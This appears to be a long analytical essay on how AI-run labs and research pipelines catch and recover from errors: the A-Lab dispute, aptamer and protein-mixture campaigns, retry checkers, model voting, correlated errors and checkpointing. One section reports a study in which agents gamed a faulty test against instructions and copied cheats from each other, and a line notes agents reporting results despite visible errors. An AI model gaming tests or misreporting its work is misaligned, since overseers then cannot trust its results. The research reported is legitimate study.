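The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so Szymanski and colleagues simulated them from the predicted structures. For each target, they trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. They made 200 versions of each pattern to imitate impurities, strain and other imperfections. To analyse a sample, the software ran the network 100 times with half its connections switched off at random. It chose the compound that came up most often and used the share of runs that agreed as its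 confidence.

A second program tested the answer with Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed mixture should give, then adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacings and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

Neither step rules out a compound that nobody included. The 100 runs share a network and training data, so they can all be wrong for the same reason (a common-cause failure). A good fit shows that a structure is compatible with the pattern, but another structure may fit just as well.

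The identifications also determined what the laboratory did next. It stopped trying recipes for a target once it identified the target as most of a sample, so a false success would end the search for a better recipe. The software recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to skip recipes whose results it could infer, which in some cases removed up to 80% of the possible experiments. A wrongly identified by-product could therefore rule out recipes that the robots had never tried.

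### The critique

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It examined the original 41 compounds and two more that people had finished by hand. The A-Lab had classed 36 of these 43 as full successes, in which the target made up most of the sample. The paper found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36.

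| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. The Materials Project, the database that supplied the predicted crystals, represents every compound as ordered, with each element in its own positions. It can therefore list the ordered version of a compound as unknown when chemists have made the disordered version for decades.

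Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, shows how this happens. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in a mixture the width changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so

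nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is close to the one quarter in the recipe, which suggests the robots weighed and mixed the powders correctly. But an ordered crystal would have produced extra peaks, including one near 21°, and the scan had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a mixed oxide of a kind chemists had studied for many years.

Better analysis of the scan could have found the evidence in this case, but not in the case of a compound of lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered crystal and the known disordered one have nearly identical patterns. Telling them apart required a different measurement rather than better software. Chemists had described the disordered compound in the 1980s, and it belongs to the same family as Naples Yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

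Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers should claim to have made a new material only if they have searched for known compounds that explain the same data and found none. For their own analysis, they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, and they did not present their fits as definitive.

### The correction

About two years after the paper appeared, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the scans by hand. The new analysis, which reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and a success rate of 63%.

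The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The confirmed group must include at least three samples in which the target made up less than half of the product.

The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. The software was right about whether a powder contained some version of the target in 36 of 40 cases. This definition settles most of the dispute about order in the A-Lab's favour, but it means giving up the claim that made the campaign famous, which was that the laboratory had discovered new materials. The critics found no new materials, and the A-Lab's team no longer claims any.

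The critique was right about novelty, but the two groups still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits too poor to rely on, while Szymanski and colleagues say they could get a satisfactory fit for each confirmed compound only by including the target. The later analysis by Szymanski's team seems stronger on this point because it used the original data and went through a second review, although the team was checking its own work.

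As with Adam's glutaminase result, repeating the experiments would probably not have exposed the problem.

### Who keeps the laboratory running

The A-Lab still needs people to handle more mundane problems. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out after midnight, and that the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

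Sisson does not count these alerts, but Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% across the laboratory's stations over a year and a half. If this means that 3.9% of samples run into trouble at each of the three stations (preparation, heating and measurement), about 11% would need help at one or more of them. In a campaign like the first one, that would be about 40 of the 353 experiments, or one roughly every ten hours.

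This is a workable rate for a laboratory with students on call, especially since people can repair one station while the others keep running. The faults are also easy to notice because they stop the work, unlike a misidentified compound, which lets the run continue without alerting anyone.

### Google's false lead

In October 2026, Google Research described a campaign in which a false lead was discovered before the end. The campaign used aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold up and bind to a particular protein. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers for thrombin, which helps blood to clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The laboratory tested about 4,400 molecules over three rounds of design and testing. Each candidate cost $1 to $3, and a round of testing took one or two weeks.

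For myoglobin, the agents at first concentrated on G-quadruplexes, strands that fold into four-stranded stacks. These bound strongly, but not only to myoglobin, and the specificity of the designs fell from 75.0% to 19.1%. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the system treated these as better molecules until controls showed that they did not really recognise the target. The agents then changed their design rules, and specificity recovered to 72.4%.

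A binding score alone cannot reveal this mistake, because a molecule that sticks to everything also sticks to myoglobin. A simple control is to run the same test with a different protein. Without a control, further rounds would probably have improved the score by making the molecules stickier in general. The A-Lab's software lacked an equally strict test of whether a known compound could explain each scan.

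The recovery is encouraging, although on this measure the campaign ended slightly below where it began. According to the paper, the agents diagnosed the problem. But Zhang reports that researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, so the campaign does not show how the agents would have done alone.

The team also checked its main assay by measuring eight thrombin aptamers individually with a separate binding test. Results from the two methods had a correlation of 0.90, but with only eight molecules, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

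### A dilution that passed the simulation

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents the aptamer work together with VERID, a framework that connects agents to laboratory robots. VERID keeps a digital twin, a software model of the robot's workspace that is continuously updated with the position and contents of every plate, well and pipette tip. Before the robot carries out a block of commands, VERID runs the commands on a copy of this model.

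In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) tested VERID with coloured dyes and water. In one test, an agent told the robot to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips needed 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

Another fault got through. The agent had to dilute four dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. The measurements showed that for three of the dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. Such an error compounds quickly. At 1.45 per step, the last well would be about 34 times too concentrated:

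2¹¹ / 1.45¹¹ ≈ 34

The agent noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to insufficient mixing. That was partly right, but a person found the cause by watching a side-view video of the wells. The robot was dispensing, mixing and drawing up liquid at the bottom, where the dense dye collected, so each transfer carried over almost 70% of the dye instead of half. Some tips also pressed against the well floor and became partly blocked.

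The simulation tracks volumes, positions and time, and every transfer was correct by those measures, but it could not predict how the dye would settle. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the average dilution factor was between 1.92 and 1.99. A factor of 1.92 would still leave the last well almost 1.6 times too concentrated, so a long dilution needs a measured calibration as well as a good protocol.

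In this case, the instruments worked and the agent detected a problem, but a person had to diagnose it. A count of hardware faults would not include that kind of help.

### Ginkgo and OpenAI

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger campaign on one narrow problem, designing mixtures for making protein without living cells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared them and returned the data. The model then took about an hour to analyse the results and propose the next experiments.

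In two months, the robots tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. The best one cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. It is now on sale, so other laboratories can test it.

People still had to interpret some of the instructions. When GPT-5 was given access to new ingredients, it specified so many for a mixture that the calculated amount of water was negative. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, using a slightly larger total volume.

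That was a sensible way to save the experiments, but it changed the concentrations. If the ingredients for a 20-microlitre mixture add up to 21, every concentration is about 5% lower than the design specified. The software would need to record the actual volume, or the model would be trained on mixtures that nobody had made. An automatic check could easily reject a negative volume of water, but a technician could also see the purpose of the design.

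### The updated Eve

The robot scientist Eve, which originally searched for drugs, now works with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes its return at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers gave the system information about yeast genes and metabolism, along with earlier studies. It proposes questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its conclusions.

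Ross King, who led the development of both Adam and Eve, says that people are still essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. The announcement reports new biological discoveries, but not how many hypotheses the system tested, how many failed or how often somebody had to help. Sparkes and colleagues published these details for Adam, including the conclusion that turned out to be wrong. Without them, the claim of "minimal human intervention" is hard to compare with the other campaigns.

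### Measuring autonomy

In 2024, Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani proposed standard measures for self-driving laboratories, including a four-level scale of autonomy. In a piecewise system, a person carries information between the equipment and the algorithm. In a semi-closed loop, the two communicate directly, but a person still performs some steps. A closed loop runs experiments and chooses the next ones without a person, and a self-motivated system would also set its own scientific goals.

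Their second measure, operational lifetime, is how long a laboratory can keep working. They distinguish assisted lifetime, when people may refill supplies or make repairs, from unassisted lifetime, when nobody helps. They also separate what a laboratory has demonstrated from what it could achieve in theory. Other measures cover speed, precision and use of materials.

The A-Lab's 17 days and Ginkgo's two months are both demonstrated assisted lifetimes. Neither figure shows how long the equipment ran before somebody had to help, which a laboratory needs to know before leaving it alone for a weekend. If the estimate of one call every ten hours is roughly right, the A-Lab's typical unassisted run would be less than a day.

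No good count exists of how often laboratories report both lifetimes. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a survey of work on materials such as gels and polymers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the literature consists of demonstrations and case studies that are hard to compare. A useful report would give the number of interventions, the purpose of each and the longest stretch between them.

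Even complete figures would leave out the A-Lab's main problem, which was whether the 41 compounds from its first campaign were new. Autonomy and lifetime measure how the laboratory runs, so both would have been the same either way.

### Why narrow loops do better

Self-driving laboratories have been most convincing when they repeat one short procedure and compare the results. The mobile robotic chemist did this with catalysts, and Ginkgo's robots did it with protein mixtures. Chen and colleagues say such laboratories most often start by optimising a single formulation. Each experiment tests one recipe and returns one or a few numbers, and established search methods work well on such problems.

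The measurement is also easier to trust. OpenAI and Ginkgo chose a protein that glows green because it gives a fast, unambiguous signal. The A-Lab had to recognise a different compound for each of its 57 targets, whereas Ginkgo's robots made essentially the same measurement more than 36,000 times, so any work to make it reliable benefits the whole campaign.

An error that inflates every reading equally leaves the ranking unchanged, as in the comparison of weather forecasts. But measurement error can change the ranking if the instrument drifts during the campaign or if one of the results comes from another laboratory. A claim to have beaten an outside benchmark is therefore more reliable if the same robots also run the benchmark.

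Picking the highest of so many readings also inflates the result, just as picking the highest test score does. If 36,000 mixtures were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the best one would appear about 21% better than the average. A narrow loop can easily correct for this by having the robots remake each leading mixture several times and using only the new readings.

Problems become harder when the result depends on a sequence of steps. Chen and colleagues' examples include gels that change with the order of mixing, the heating schedule or their age. A mistake may show up only at the end, and the same recipe can give different results if the sample's history differs. Repeating the recipe therefore tests the whole procedure as well as the mixture.

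Even a narrow loop is dependable only while its score measures what the scientist wants. Otherwise, it can efficiently optimize the wrong thing. The myoglobin campaign had a repetitive assay and a numerical score, but its designs still lost most of their specificity. False readings also misdirected La Agente Óptima's search for a contact angle.

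## How chains recover from errors

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that one mistake ruins the whole run, but people and many automated systems can recover from mistakes. When code crashes, an agent can read the error message and try again, and a robot can repeat a measurement that failed its quality check. If a pipeline catches most mistakes before they reach the next stage, the chain can be reliable even when its steps are fairly unreliable.

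### Repeating a step until it passes

Suppose a step gives a right output with probability p. A checker then catches a share s of the wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. After every rejection, the step runs again. On any one attempt, the chance of a right output that passes is p(1 − f), and the chance of a wrong output that passes is (1 − p)(1 − s). Since the loop ends only when something passes, the chance that the accepted output is right is

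q = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose a step produces a correct output 90% of the time (p = 0.90), and a checker rejects 80% of wrong outputs (s = 0.80) and 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05). If the step is rerun until the checker accepts its output, the probability that the accepted output is correct is q = 0.855/0.875, or about 0.977. Twelve such steps in a row succeed about 76% of the time, compared with 28% without the checker, and each step needs only 1.14 attempts on average.

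Sinha and colleagues calculate that if nothing corrects an error, a chain whose steps each succeed with probability p has an even chance of success at a length of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is between six and seven steps when p is 90%, and about 30 when p is 97.7%.

Written as odds, the retry formula is simpler:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − s)

The checker in the example multiplies the odds by 4.75. False alarms mostly slow the chain down. A checker that rejected half of all right outputs would still give a q of about 0.957, but each step would need more than two attempts on average. Missed errors matter much more. If the checker caught 95% of wrong outputs instead of 80%, the twelve-step chain would succeed 93% of the time. If it used only the weak test from *SCIRIGOR*, which compares figures with results files, the chain would succeed just 34% of the time.

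Checking a step doesn't require the skill to perform it, which is a good reason for optimism about long pipelines. For example, noticing that a yield exceeds 100% is far easier than running the reaction.

The formula assumes that retries are independent, so earlier attempts affect neither the chance that a new one is right nor how the checker judges it. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on 90% of steps and always fails on the other 10%. Its average success rate is the same, but retrying a failed step only gives the checker more chances to miss the error. The checker will let a wrong output through after five attempts on average, and q will be 0.90, as if there were no checker.

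Limiting retries helps in that case. If the pipeline stops at the first rejection, 80% of the hopeless steps end in a visible stop, compared with 51% if it allows three attempts.

### Errors with visible symptoms

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 57 imaging tasks from published research. In each task, the agent has to reconstruct an image from indirect measurements, such as the X-ray projections from a CT scan. It must prepare the data, write code that models the physics of the measurement and choose a reconstruction method.

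In one test, the agent only wrote a plan, which experts judged. In another, it received a correct plan and wrote the code modules, which had to pass numerical tests. In the end-to-end test, it did everything itself and had up to five rounds to revise its work based on what happened when the code ran. The table groups Claude Opus 4.6's end-to-end successes by its results on the two separate tests.

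| | Plan right | Plan wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All code modules right | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| At least one module wrong | 8 of 22 (36%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

The agent succeeded on 17 tasks, 12 of them despite failing at least one of the separate tests of the parts. It failed two of the seven tasks on which it got both parts right, which Chen and colleagues attribute to problems in joining the modules.

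Repair explains only some of the 12 successes. The agent wrote a new plan and new code for the end-to-end run, so it may sometimes have got them right the second time. Some mistakes made little difference. In a task on black hole video, the agent left out the model of how the image moves between frames, but the test images changed slowly, so the result was still close enough to pass.

The CT task is a clearer case of repair. The agent's modules had failed the separate tests because of mismatched conventions and wrong scaling. In the end-to-end run, arrays of the wrong shape and a large image error exposed the problems, and the agent had a working method by the fifth round. Some of this feedback came from a score against a reference image, which a scientist imaging something new would not have.

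Agents did much worse on errors that caused no obvious failure. An MRI scanner has several receiver coils, and the software that combines their signals must correct for places where the coils are less sensitive. In one task, every model left out this correction. The code ran normally and its output had the right shape, but parts of the image were too dark. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted this task 50 times and made the same mistake in 47 runs.

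When only 6% of attempts succeed, even a good checker is inadequate. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.05 as before, about 77% of the outputs it accepts on this task would be wrong. Errors of this type, where the code is consistent but uses the wrong sign, scale, axis order or normalisation, made up 42% of module failures in the benchmark.

Better tools for finding symptoms probably help agents recover from errors. Claude Code, which could install packages, explore files and debug freely, solved 32 of the 57 tasks, compared with 17 for the best model in the team's own harness. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so debugging may not account for the whole gap. Finding a symptom doesn't help if the agent reports its result anyway, as agents in AutoResearchEval often did.

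### Redundancy and voting

A pipeline can also do the same work several times and compare the answers, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a wrong output. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method feeds the same inputs to three identical machines and takes the majority answer.

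If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 10% therefore falls to 2.8%. The component that counts the votes can also fail, with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting keeps errors under control only if ε, the vote counter's error rate, is below one sixth. The system's error rate then settles slightly above ε, so the system can't be more reliable than its vote counter. If ε is above one sixth, the system's error rate drifts towards one half, where the output carries no information. Von Neumann's full construction, which also computes between votes, needs ε below 0.73%.

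Von Neumann estimated that if the machinery triples with every further step, a calculation 160 steps deep would need more components than there are electrons in the universe. His second design carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and restores the majority value across the bundle after every operation. If components fail once in 200 operations, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

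In their 1962 analysis of triple redundancy in computers, Lyons and Vanderkulk noted that the copied unit could be a complete computer or something as small as an adder. The size of the unit greatly affects how often a chain succeeds. If a chain has twelve steps that are each right 90% of the time, and three copies vote after every step, it succeeds 71% of the time. If the three copies instead run all twelve steps and vote once at the end, at least two of them are right only 19% of the time, which is worse than running a single copy.

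### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting after every step to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

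Each move is a separate call to the model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The harness repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, which is roughly what the team saw when answers were short. With k = 1, the system has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. With k = 2, it has a 35% chance, and with k = 3, the setting MAKER used, it has a 99.9% chance. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

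These figures depend on errors being nearly independent. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps in the full puzzle were harder for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The harness discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, because they more often contained confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

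Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan. They distinguish execution from insight, which includes forming ideas and strategies, and tested only execution. Each call needed only the strategy, which the prompt supplied, and the position of the disks. Each move also had one right answer, short enough for the harness to compare exactly.

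Research tasks often lack the features that MAKER's method relies on. The plan may be wrong, and a later stage may need a detail from much earlier. Two sound analyses of the same data can differ in nearly every line, so the harness would need something other than exact matching to check whether they agree. Repeating an experiment costs more than repeating a model call. The method seems best suited to the small, well-defined parts of a pipeline, such as converting units or copying values from a table into a database.

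### Shared blind spots

Voting can't correct a common-cause failure, because the voters all make the same mistake. On the MRI task in *Imaging-101*, all seven models would have voted for an uncorrected image. In another task, which used laser pulses to see around a corner, the data needed two corrections before reconstruction, and none of the seven models' plans included both in the right form.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so shared errors may not disappear as models improve.

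The table compares majority votes with the best single model in two studies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models questions about Colombian law. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families to judge how short statements relate to each other, or which explanation better fits a situation.

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
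|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Relations between statements, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relations between statements, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a user may not know in advance which model is best. Still, Kohli calculated that nine independent judges should have reached about 94% on the first set of statements. To measure how much independent information a panel provides, he used

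effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be debatable, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

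Average correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often all the models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model missed the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. No vote could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote can only select an answer that some model has given. With only 330 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

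For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept a wrong claim:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% get past both, and with 0.26, 8.2% do.

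Suppose the twelve-step pipeline accepts an output only when both checkers do, and each has an independent 5% false-alarm rate. The chain would succeed 94% of the time if the checkers' misses were independent and 87% if their misses had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 76% for a single checker. A second checker that misses some of the same errors therefore still helps, but less than its accuracy alone would suggest.

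Choosing a second checker from another model family does little to reduce shared misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so it seems better to choose a checker by its measured accuracy than by its model family. The models judged fixed claims, and correlations may be higher when one model checks another's work.

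### Errors that spread between agents

Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which their instructions forbade.

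When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn a working method from the record. The second explanation better fits the fact that agents copied rejected cheats.

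The retry formula may not hold when an agent can read a rejected attempt, because its next attempt may not be independent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had seen an empty record. Within a single conversation, the rates were 70% and 32%. A harness could therefore hide rejected work from the next agent and pass on only the reason for the rejection, which the agent may need to make the repair.

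Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning about the faulty test, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The results differ by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work could not pass. The experiments therefore show how a forbidden shortcut spreads, but an honest mistake in a data file may spread more or less easily.

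### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a pipeline can make any number of mistakes and still end with a trustworthy result. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. As Aaronson (2026) summarised it, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower growth than any exponential.

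Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies also wrote their results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so although a model may have tried hundreds of false ideas first, none of them can leave a gap in a proof that passes.

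In the retry formula, s is 1, so q is also 1 for any p above zero. A low success rate only increases the number of attempts needed. Even with no checks until the end, twelve steps that each succeed 90% of the time would need about 3.5 complete attempts on average to produce one good result. Nobody even needs to follow the whole argument. Hexagon, the site that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels the paper's text as primarily AI-generated and the human understanding of it as "some parts".

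People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did this for OpenAI's theorem and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the result, with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is correct and important for theory, but it gives no faster way to solve a practical problem, and a proof checker can't assess that kind of significance.

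### Final tests in the empirical sciences

An empirical science comes closest to this when another laboratory can test its final product directly, without trusting the pipeline that produced it.

| Result | Final test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A catalyst or a mixture for making protein | Make it again and measure its performance | A wrong explanation of why it works |
| A molecule that binds to one protein | Measure binding to that protein and to others | Binding to a protein nobody tested |
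| A weather forecasting method | Compare new forecasts with the weather that follows | Faults that appear only in rare conditions |
| A new crystal | Measure its structure in several ways and search for known compounds | A known compound that nobody considered |
| The effect of certain neurons on walking | Repeat the experiment and analyse it with separate software | A bias that both experiments share |

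Weather forecasting may have the best of these tests, because the outcome is known within days and the forecaster can't influence it. Catalysts and protein mixtures also have good tests, since remaking one takes far less time than the search that found it. The test for the neurons is much weaker as a final check, because it amounts to a second study.

All of these tests can make mistakes, which matters most when a pipeline tries many ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right, and a laboratory test rejects 95% of wrong ideas and accepts 95% of right ones. By the retry formula, an idea that passes has only about a 2% chance of being right. With a proof checker, any idea that passed would be right, and finding one would take about 1,000 attempts.

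Further tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Each pass multiplies the odds that an idea is right by 19, so an idea that passes three tests has an 87% chance of being right, and one that passes four has a 99% chance. If the tests only repeat the same measurement, their errors may not be independent. For example, a hundred more X-ray scans would not have settled the identity of the A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony.

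## Where to place checks, and what checks achieve

No pipeline in the empirical sciences can test every output as thoroughly as a proof checker tests a proof. Each check uses a scientist's or an instrument's time, or delays later stages. A laboratory therefore has to balance the research time it gives up to checking against the work it loses when it finds errors late. Engineers have studied this trade-off in supercomputing, where the progress of long calculations must be saved, and in factories, where managers decide which stages to inspect.

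### How often to check

A supercomputer may run one job for days on thousands of processors, some of which will fail along the way. The software therefore saves the state of the job at intervals and returns to the last save after a crash. Suppose each save takes C hours, crashes come every M hours on average, and the job saves once every T hours. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, which is T/2 hours on average. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), that average holds whatever the statistical distribution of the failures. So

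wasted share of time ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The total time spent on saving and on repeating lost work is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at a save interval of T = √(2CM), where C is the time one save takes and M is the average time between crashes. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, credit the formula to Young. If a save takes half an hour and crashes come every 16 hours on average, the best interval is 4 hours. An eighth of the time then goes to saving and another eighth to repeating lost work.

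Young's rule assumes that the job stops as soon as something fails. After a silent failure, a pipeline carries on until the next check, so it loses the whole interval instead of half of it:

wasted share of time ≈ C/T + T/M

The best interval is now √(CM). With a half-hour check and an error every 16 hours, that is about 2.8 hours, and the waste rises from 25% to 35%.

Both formulas assume that errors arrive at a constant rate, that they are rare within one interval, and that repeating work takes as long as doing it the first time. The formula for silent errors also assumes that the check finds every error and never raises a false alarm. Assuming that errors are rare has little effect on the result here, even though about one interval in six would contain an error. An exact calculation gives 2.6 hours of work between checks, and the project takes 40% longer than it would without errors or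 checks.

The overhead also changes slowly around the best interval. Checking every 5.7 hours, half as often as the formula recommends, raises it from 40% to 55%. This helps because few laboratories know M, and one that overestimated M by a factor of four would check every 5.7 hours.

The assumption of a perfect check matters much more. In a 40-hour project with an error every 16 hours on average, the chance of an error-free result without checks is 8%. If the laboratory checks every 2.8 hours but catches only 80% of errors, and later checks never find what earlier ones missed, the chance rises to just under 60%. Even constant checking would raise it only to 61%, because one in five errors would still get through. Catching 95% of errors while still checking every 2.8 hours would raise it to 87%. The spacing of checks mainly affects how much work the laboratory has to repeat.

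### How many old versions to keep

Some errors are detected long after they happen. Aupy and colleagues proved that this delay hardly changes the best interval between saves, because it adds the same lost time to every error however often the job saves. But it affects how many old saves to keep, since the latest ones may already contain the error.

If the delay averages d hours and follows an exponential distribution, the chance that an error is older than all of the last k saves is at most

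e^(−(k − 1)T/d)

With a save every 4 hours and an average delay of 8 hours before a fault is detected, keeping the last three saves leaves a risk of up to 37% that all of them were made after the fault. Keeping ten reduces that risk to about 1%. Old saves also let an engineer return an agent to a point before it read faulty data, as the repair in the hERG experiment required.

Saving and checking also don't have to happen together. Aupy and colleagues recommend several saves for each check when saving takes less time than checking, with one save directly after the check so that a clean version always exists. Copying a project folder takes seconds, while reviewing it may take an hour, so a computational pipeline can save after every stage and have a person check much less often. When a check fails, that person can find the first bad output among the saves and restart from the stage that produced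 it. A wet laboratory can't always restart this way, because saving doesn't restore a sample that the robot has used up.

### Stages with unequal costs

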